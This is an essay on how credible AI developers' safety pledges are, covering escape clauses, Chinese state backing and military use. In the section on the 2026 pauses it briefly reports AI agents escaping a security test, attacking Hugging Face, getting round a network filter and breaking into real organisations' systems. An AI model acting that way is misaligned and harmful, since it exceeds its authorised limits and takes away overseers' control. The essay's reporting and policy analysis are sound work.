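OpenAI wrote at the start of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it was "becoming even more careful" as its systems came closer to artificial general intelligence. In April 2025 it announced several changes to the framework, including that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it needed to be able to respond to shifts in the frontier landscape.

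OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

These conditions offer some protection, and the public acknowledgement would give a foreign government some warning. But the last two become easier to meet as the competitor's safeguards get weaker. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's scored 80, a competitor's release of a dangerous model with safeguards at 40 would let OpenAI drop to 45 and still be more protective. OpenAI could also argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. The strength of its promise would then depend on the least careful company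 able to build such a model.

OpenAI also decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The people who have to compete with DeepSeek or Google would therefore judge whether that competition excuses OpenAI from its pledge. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory.

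### Promises that lapse without an announcement

A critic quoted in Briefly's news digest *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* said that the same revision dropped the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI left this off its list of changes. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular job, and it can bring back abilities that the developer had suppressed. The critic's claim doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped running the tests. But if the critic is right, OpenAI gave no reason for the change, and a foreign official who read only its announcement would have missed it.

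In a milder case, Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, radiological weapons or nuclear weapons, and did not explain why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing. Even so, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview six weeks later because of its hacking ability.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Google and Meta had also retreated from promises to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. xAI had less to withdraw because its framework did not tie thresholds to release decisions.

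The clearest Chinese revision was the removal of "uncontrollable elements" from the 2025 China framework. CAICT led that change to the shared text, so no individual company had to announce a retreat. Zhipu's failure to publish the framework it promised at Seoul is closer to a silent lapse.

Even if no Chinese signatory had ever openly withdrawn a promise, that would be weak evidence that their commitments are stable. Zhipu and Alibaba had not published a policy by July 2026, so they had no public policy to weaken, and DeepSeek's dates only from December. Anthropic looks more changeable partly because it has published nine versions of its policy and a list of the differences. A rival that punished it for each revision would therefore be rewarding companies that keep their rules secret.

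### When a promise depends on the other side

The American companies' conditions differ in what a company must know about its competitors before it may loosen its safeguards or must delay a model.

| Policy | What happens | What the company must know | If it can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency | That a "clearly bad actor", such as a "rogue state", is close to causing a global catastrophe | The restrictions stay |
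| Anthropic, 2025 | It may lower its safeguards | That a competitor has crossed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards stay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It may adjust its requirements | That a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The requirements stay |
| Anthropic, 2026, competitors are careful | It will match their safeguards and delay its own models if necessary | That every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | No duty to delay |
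| Anthropic, 2026, Anthropic is ahead | It will delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | That no competitor will soon have such a model | No duty to delay |

Anthropic's earlier policies kept its safeguards in place unless it had evidence that another developer was reckless, but since February 2026 it has had to delay only if it has evidence that all other developers are careful or far behind. Most leading Chinese developers publish very little about dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic could seldom have that evidence. Their secrecy alone could therefore release Anthropic from any duty to delay, even if they were testing carefully.

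Both duties also apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in areas that affect the balance of power. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one year.

A promise that depends on what competitors do is least reassuring to the other country when reassurance matters most. While Chinese models are well behind, American companies have little reason to hurry, and Beijing has little reason to worry that they will cut corners. If a Chinese company catches up, American companies will be under more pressure and their promises may lapse. DeepSeek's sliding tiers have a similar weakness.

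A single mistake can also end two promises of this kind. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each promise to maintain their safeguards as long as the other does, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has stopped. The chance that neither makes this mistake is 81% (0.9²) over one year and about 53% over three. If one company makes it and lowers its safeguards, the other then has a real reason to lower its own.

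A pledge with an escape clause can be more credible than an absolute one. Hardly anyone would believe a company that promised to hold back while a reckless competitor overtook it, so a rival would have to guess when the company would really abandon that promise. By stating its conditions in advance, the company removes that guesswork and gives the rival a reason to behave well. States also write exits into their agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, had suggested escape clauses for if-then commitments in 2024.

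This reply makes conditional promises more believable as descriptions of what a company will do. Such promises help a rival government only if it can tell whether the condition holds and can influence it. Beijing could order every Chinese developer to publish its tests, but Anthropic still wouldn't have to match them if xAI, for example, were close to a highly capable model and couldn't make a strong case for its safety. A company can also change its pledge with much less notice than a treaty requires. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish policy changes before they took effect, but since February 2026 it has been free to publish them on the same day.

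### The pauses of 2026

American companies did hold back in the second half of 2026, even when it delayed their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

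OpenAI announced a longer list of restrictions in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it stopped a training run after an agent got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

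Anthropic's restraint also followed accidents, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Six months before this restraint, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so the pledge can't have caused it. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, even if its policy did not require it, and that summer it did so. It most likely paused because of an emergency and its managers' judgement.

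OpenAI's framework seems to have had more influence. In early August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began giving selected customers access, with limits on advanced cyber uses. The threshold appears to have changed how OpenAI released Astra but didn't stop it from doing so.

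OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like the procedure the companies promised at Seoul, in which a company tests a model, gets a bad result and withholds the model. But OpenAI might have shelved it without any pledge, because few customers want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

These decisions are better evidence than a signature, but they would be stronger evidence if nothing had gone wrong in public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is 30% confident that a company is careful. After the company's agents have publicly attacked another firm, 90% of careful companies would pause, but so would 60% of careless ones, because they also worry about lawsuits and losing customers. A pause would therefore raise the rival's confidence only to about 39%. If the company instead paused over a private test result, as 40% of careful companies but only 5% of careless ones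 would, the rival's confidence would rise to about 77%.

Beijing could reasonably conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will pause for some weeks when they lose control of their systems. This matters to Beijing because a runaway American agent could attack Chinese computers as easily as American ones. But the pauses are almost no evidence of what the companies would do with a powerful model that obeyed its instructions perfectly, or of whether they would wait if a Chinese competitor were catching up.

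In April, thezvi promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Anthropic's summer halt probably doesn't qualify, because it covered only some of the company's training and testing. Its later decision to postpone pre-training its next model by two months comes closer, because it delays a whole model.

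## Does state organisation make the Chinese pledges more credible?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026. A Chinese company might have less choice, because a ministry guides the alliance behind the AIIA commitments and Chinese officials can severely punish a company that displeases them. Washington could take this as a reason to trust the Chinese pledge more than the American ones, although the officials who can enforce the pledge can also tell a company to ignore it.

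### From the ministry to the companies

The companies that signed the pledge are linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) through the AIIA and CAICT. MIIT both regulates and promotes Chinese industry, and CAICT is its research institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, says that CAICT's experts often publish articles setting out the ministry's views and contribute to policy and legislation. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also secretary-general of the AIIA.

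| Body | What it can make a company do | What it can't make a company do |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Follow binding rules in the industries it regulates | Pay a penalty under the pledge, which doesn't contain one |
| CAICT | Nothing by itself, though companies may want its approval | Hand over a model or its test records |
| AIIA | Nothing by itself, though it can invite companies to sign | Sign the pledge or stay in it |

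The ministry could also press a company informally, which is hard to see from abroad. CAICT has to rely more on incentives. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps them win customers. In the first round of its safety benchmark, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models and again kept the scores anonymous.

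The AIIA seems to have even less control over its members. It had more than 500 in 2021, but only 17 companies were on the first list of signatories, so members evidently didn't have to sign.

The signatories include China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The state owns China Mobile and China Telecom and chooses who runs them, so it could order them to test their models whether or not they had signed anything. With a private company such as DeepSeek, officials have to use regulation, rewards or informal pressure.

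### Where CnAISDA fits

CnAISDA, the network that relaunched the commitments in July 2025, is outside this chain of command, although CAICT is one of its members. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. When they wrote, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its British counterpart had started with more than 100 staff and £50 million a year.

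CnAISDA has government support, but its exact standing with the government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support, and Elmgren and colleagues report that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. Official support could help CnAISDA bring companies and foreign experts together, but it doesn't give the association power to enforce a pledge.

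### Who signed in July 2025?

Elmgren and colleagues, who noted DeepSeek's absence, disagreed with the reader who called the document a work plan. The 2025 framework and CAICT's accompanying statement settle most of that dispute.

According to CAICT's statement, published with CnAISDA's text, Yu released the framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), among others. The statement names no company as a signatory, so Alibaba and Tencent are missing from it as well as DeepSeek. Elmgren and colleagues may have known of a list that CAICT left out of its statement, but without such a list, DeepSeek's absence shows nothing about its attitude to safety.

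But "work plan" is a poor description of the document. It has no schedule and assigns no tasks to the AIIA. All seven commitments are for companies to carry out, such as red-teaming a model before release, and the preamble calls them a code of conduct. The nearest thing to a plan is CAICT's promise to implement the framework with the "signing companies" (签署企业), which could mean those that signed in 2024 or those that would sign the new version later.

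The 2025 framework was probably a revised pledge that research institutions published before any company had signed it. Washington can still hold DeepSeek to its December 2024 promise to red-team its models, but probably not to the promise to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, which appears only in the 2025 text. The framework is better evidence of what government-linked institutions want companies to do than of what the companies have agreed to.

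### What ministry backing might add

In January 2025, Singer argued that MIIT's backing gives the Chinese pledge particular weight, because Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones do and industry initiatives usually follow official priorities. AIIA texts have also foreshadowed regulation before, so a company might read the pledge as early notice of what officials will soon require.

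A company that openly defied the pledge would probably risk more than its reputation. Singer mentions an $8.2 billion state fund for AI investment and Premier Li Qiang's invitation to DeepSeek's chief executive to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. Companies would not want to lose such funding and access, and they also need the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to approve their models before a public launch.

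Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, supports part of this argument. It found that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. A lab with that attitude would probably take a pledge seriously only as long as it believed that officials cared about it.

### Officials at the laboratories

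Several events in 2026 suggest how Beijing uses its power over AI companies. That summer, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended talks with the authorities on limiting exports of their best models and on tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

In September the CAC sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to interview executives and staff. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, citing The Information, reported that the regulator wanted to know whether the companies had sent users' data, possibly including military and police information, to Anthropic's Claude. Doing so could have broken China's data security laws.

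Another set of visits is closer to the subject of the pledges. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary published after the September summit, that the government has sent CAC and NDRC officials to Chinese labs to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. If those talks lead a company to hold back a model because it is dangerous, they will have achieved something the AIIA pledge doesn't require.

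These reports make it easier to believe that a company would be punished for defying the government, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be punished for breaking the pledge. DeepSeek had signed the AIIA commitments and Moonshot was not among the first signatories, yet both received the same kind of visit from the same regulator. The CAC was investigating a possible breach of the law. The agencies that reportedly visited the labs did not include MIIT, the ministry behind the pledge.

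A limit on releases does not always amount to restraint, either. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would cover the core technology of models that are trained on sensitive data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the proposal restricts only transfers abroad, not what companies may build or use at home, so an American official could reasonably see it as China protecting its technology.

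The controls also allow many open-weight releases, since they exempt open-source technology that is already public and offer automatic licences for some other exports. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, days after the proposal.

DeepSeek published its own policy on dangerous releases about six weeks later. Officials may have asked for it, or the company may have acted on its own. Z.ai has been working on a framework with Concordia AI. Lee and Hedlin suggest a possible template with three categories. Developers could publish "green zone" models in full, would release "yellow zone" models in stages or only through controlled access, and would hold back "red zone" models pending review. This template would at least give visiting officials something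 specific to ask about.

### What the state can undo

State backing makes a pledge stronger only while the state wants companies to keep it. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that since 2017 Beijing has used technology to drive economic growth when it felt technologically weak and tightened control when it felt strong. They thought DeepSeek's success had made Beijing's next move harder to predict, because China had become more confident about its technology while its economy was struggling.

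Companies can influence these swings too. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that some influential technology companies have changed policies at the draft stage. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI were stricter in draft than in final form. If companies can soften a draft law, they can presumably also persuade officials not to press them about a voluntary pledge.

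In December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, responded to American calls to slow down by saying "Development is paramount". The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also reports that he supported restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. An official who shared his priorities might still not want a signatory to delay a profitable model over a less serious danger.

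The effect of state control is easier to see by going back to the invented example of five independent companies, which had about a 59% chance of all complying when each was 90% reliable. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that Beijing enforces the pledge, which makes each company 98% likely to comply, and a 30% chance that it tells all five to ignore the pledge and they obey. The chance that all five comply is then

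0.70 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 63%

That is slightly better than before, even though each company is now only about 69% likely to comply. But the chance that none complies has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 30%. On these numbers, a rival should prefer the state-run arrangement if it mainly fears one careless lab, and the independent companies if it mainly fears a coordinated national push.

### Who would own a breach?

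MIIT's double role is another reason for doubt, because CAICT answers to a ministry whose job includes helping the signatories grow. CCID, which helped release the 2025 version, is under the same ministry and works mainly on industrial development. If a signatory's tests threatened to delay an important product, both institutes would have reasons to interpret the pledge leniently.

MIIT also can't speak for the whole government, so a signatory that annoyed MIIT wouldn't necessarily have trouble with the CAC. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the CAC, the NDRC, the science and foreign ministries, the security services and the military among the other bodies with a role in AI. It argues that in both China and the United States, authority often rests with people who lack the skills to test models rather than with those who know most about testing them.

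Beijing can take some of the credit for the AIIA commitments without accepting responsibility when a company breaks them. In its statement, CAICT credited "China" with actively promoting the companies' voluntary commitments and said that foreign experts had praised the results. But the commitments are officially a matter of industry self-discipline, and the 2025 text doesn't mention MIIT, so if a breach caused harm abroad, Beijing could say that it had never promised anything.

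If a Chinese company broke a pledge, outsiders might never hear about it. China has little independent press, and customers or campaigners have few ways to make a company disclose its records through the courts. The accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot were sending data to Claude came from Anthropic, an American competitor. If a Chinese company skipped a safety test before release, there would be no such evidence abroad.

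The newest Chinese pact has many of the same weaknesses. On 4 November 2026, CAICT and other founders, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a self-discipline convention on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures: four on trust, security, governance and user protection, and four on connecting agents, making them compatible, spreading access to them and speeding up their use in industry. The 20 founding organisations accept oversight by industry associations and the public, but the article doesn't mention penalties or a role for a regulator.

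Companies sign such documents often. The AIIA drafted a general self-discipline pledge in 2019. In July 2026, TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that 31 companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, were among the first to sign another industry association's pact on agents and personal data. This supports Singer's view that companies go along with what officials want, but it also means one more signature reveals very little about any particular company. Some of the stronger protections aren't voluntary. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* notes that the government imposes a number of China's AI safeguards.

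### What independence is worth in the United States

American companies have looser ties to their government, so Beijing can learn less about Washington's intentions from their pledges. In the invented example, an expensive act of restraint raised a rival's confidence in a company by 42 points, but in the government by only about four. If the rival thought the government was 70% likely to be restrained when the company was, and 20% likely when it wasn't, the same act would raise its confidence in the government by 21 points. A Chinese company's restraint could be this informative if Beijing had clearly approved it.

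The US government has done little to back its companies' promises. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. They put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government would learn very little about the US government even if Anthropic kept all its promises.

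But American companies can disagree with their government in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Congress had not passed even the reporting bills when he did so. American companies can also sue the government, and their employees can talk to reporters or members of Congress. If the White House secretly pressed a company to drop its safeguards, the Chinese government would have a fair chance of learning about it from news reports.

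That chance is limited. A company that wants a government contract may keep quiet, staff on classified projects can't legally talk about them, and a company that agrees with the White House has no reason to object.

Chinese experts also disagree in public, within limits. The Free Press Journal reports that the scholar Gong Ke urged mandatory incident reporting at the same December forum. But recommending a policy is much safer than revealing that a ministry has told a company to ignore its safety tests. Washington would be less likely to hear about such an order from inside China.

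### What would tell the two readings apart

Washington can read the AIIA pledge as a commitment that Beijing wants companies to keep or as a text that Beijing likes having but won't enforce. The events of 2026 fit the second reading somewhat better. Officials visited labs over data leaks and possible limits on releases, but no agency is publicly known to have penalised a company for breaking the AIIA commitments.

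A clear test would be whether officials penalise a signatory for something that only the pledge forbids. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each released an ordinary model without red-teaming it, and neither broke any law. If officials then delayed only the signatory's next launch, the pledge would have made a difference. If they treated both companies alike, as the CAC did with DeepSeek and Moonshot over data, Washington would have evidence of the Chinese government's power but not of the pledge's effect.

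A conflict between safety and the ministry's own plans would be more informative. MIIT might want factories to adopt a new agent quickly while the developer's tests showed that it ignored instructions to stop. If the ministry accepted a delay of several months and explained why, that would be a credible signal from the state as well as the company, because both would have given up faster adoption for safety. If the agent was released on schedule, the pledge would have failed in the kind of case that matters most to a foreign government relying on it.

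The timing of policy changes could also help show whether the state is directing the companies. Independent companies usually revise their policies at different times and for different reasons. If several Chinese signatories stopped publishing safety results in the same month without a shared technical reason, officials would probably have told them to. A simultaneous move to publish detailed results would also suggest an official instruction, though one the US government would welcome.

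## Do the pledges cover military and intelligence use?

If China's industry ministry delayed a factory agent because the agent ignored orders to stop, Washington would learn something about Chinese safety policy, but not whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was already using the same agent. Each government fears the other's deliberate use of AI as well as accidents and criminals. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists military use and mass surveillance among the possible flashpoints between them.

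None of the three main pledges mentions defence or intelligence work, and neither do the four layers of control in the 2026 accord. But these texts also have no clause exempting work for armies or spy agencies, so a Seoul signatory that trained a frontier model for an intelligence agency would still have to assess the model's risks and keep them below the company's threshold.

But the promises restrict the company, not its customer. If a company tests a model properly, protects the weights and sells it to an air force that uses it to choose targets, the company has kept its word. The nearest each text comes to the subject is roughly this:

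| Text | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Testing for national security dangers before "major public releases" | Models supplied only to a government agency |
| Seoul commitments | Assessing risks from "foreseeable use and misuse" | Whether a company counts its own government's use as a risk |
| AIIA commitments | Testing in fields "such as industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law" | Defence and policing, which aren't on the list |
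| 2026 accord | Controls to ensure that technology "behaves as intended", as The Western Journal quotes it | Harm that the customer intends |

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text describes home governments as advisers and recipients of confidential details, but never as potentially dangerous users. The text also links thresholds to international agreements, which helps a little. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so a signatory company's threshold shouldn't allow it to help either government make a biological weapon, but no comparable treaty stops the two countries from using AI to hack each other.

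The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) require red-teaming before a company releases or updates a model. A model built to order for the PLA might never be released in the ordinary sense, so the requirement might not cover it. The signatories also promise to keep AI "people-centered" and to follow the principle of "AI for good", but any army could argue that defending its country meets both tests.

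In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected to the secrecy of the NSA-led framework for reviewing new models. The framework gives the US government priority access to these models, and none of the pledges limits how the government uses that access.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Any limits on military use come mostly from companies' own policies. Google, OpenAI and Meta all signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and within 19 months all three had loosened their rules on military work without breaking those commitments.

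Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which rules out much less. In an accompanying post, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security". That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

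OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said it rewrote the policies to make them clearer. The news site The Intercept reported the removal two days later. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to stop hostile drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

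Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibits military and espionage uses, but Meta has made exceptions. On 4 November 2024 it announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. It later did the same for allied governments. To Beijing, this looks worse than having no rule, because the ban now applies to China's forces but not to the US and allied forces that China worries about.

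The ban wasn't stopping China's forces either. Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the PLA had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of whether a company can maintain a limit that its own government opposes. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

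American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than the public. By January 2026 those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute over those two prohibitions went as follows:

1. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.
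2. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.
3. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
4. On 26 February Dario Amodei refused publicly, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".
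5. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon's argument has some force. In a democracy, people have good reason to want elected leaders, not a supplier, to decide how the armed forces fight, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, the uses Anthropic prohibited. If that was true, the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits. Even so, a rival would have less reason to rely on company limits, because Hegseth's January order covered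 every AI supplier, not just Anthropic.

Even if the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's two limits, Beijing would have gained very little. One protects only Americans. The other would matter to Chinese soldiers, but Anthropic offered it because it thought Claude was too unreliable for that use, so a better model might have removed the objection. Offensive hacking, probably a more immediate worry for Beijing, was allowed all along.

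Anthropic also couldn't have checked whether the Pentagon was obeying the limits, which were purely contractual. The company couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down the model after delivery. Beijing would have been relying on the Pentagon's promise to Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled mostly in the company's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the government's behaviour didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth's formal determination, one of his under secretaries had written to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying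 Anthropic's Mythos model.

A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on the second designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority read "any person" as including a supplier with no hostile intent.

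The majority's reasoning matters more to a rival than the result. Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude after delivery, but it could train the model beforehand to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Refusals trained into the model are the only kind of company limit that doesn't depend on the customer's good faith, and the court has now accepted them as grounds for excluding the company. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that is open about its safety restrictions.

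Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. On 18 November the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018. For now, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though MeriTalk notes that they may use it elsewhere.

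Anthropic held its limit and never signed the clause. It lost a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that didn't care about the limits would be unlikely to accept such losses, so this is some of the strongest evidence of sincerity that any signatory has produced.

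But the limit didn't restrain the state, because a company's refusal keeps a capability from its government only if every other company able to supply it also refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Even Judge Lin said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

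Chinese officials could follow all this in the press. In April, *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, covered an early ruling and the weapons and surveillance at issue. A Chinese reader could admire Anthropic and still conclude that an American company cannot keep its limits when the Pentagon demands otherwise.

### Chinese models and the PLA

At least two AIIA signatories, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have published bans on military use and later released models without them. DeepSeek's model licence of October 2023 prohibited using its models "for military use in any way", which on its face included use by the PLA. The licence still covered V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, the month of the AIIA commitments. A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Zhipu also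 ruled out military purposes in its 2023 licence for ChatGLM-6B, but released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in 2025.

DeepSeek and Zhipu probably changed their licences to attract developers, who prefer simple terms, rather than to please the PLA. The bans on military use that they dropped were in their own licences, and nothing in the AIIA commitments required them to keep those bans. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 doesn't replace its ban, because the policy's four risk areas concern what a model can do, not which government is using it.

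A fair amount of evidence suggests that the PLA wants these models. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters couldn't verify this independently, and the official's government was trying to justify its chip export controls. That October Reuters reported on records it had seen itself, including a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

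The tenders are better evidence because the PLA had no obvious reason to write them for American readers. But a tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy. It doesn't show what the unit received or whether the developer took part. A contractor can download DeepSeek's weights and build a military system without telling DeepSeek. Washington therefore can't treat PLA use of an open-weight model as proof that its developer broke its pledge, and the developer can't promise that such use won't happen.

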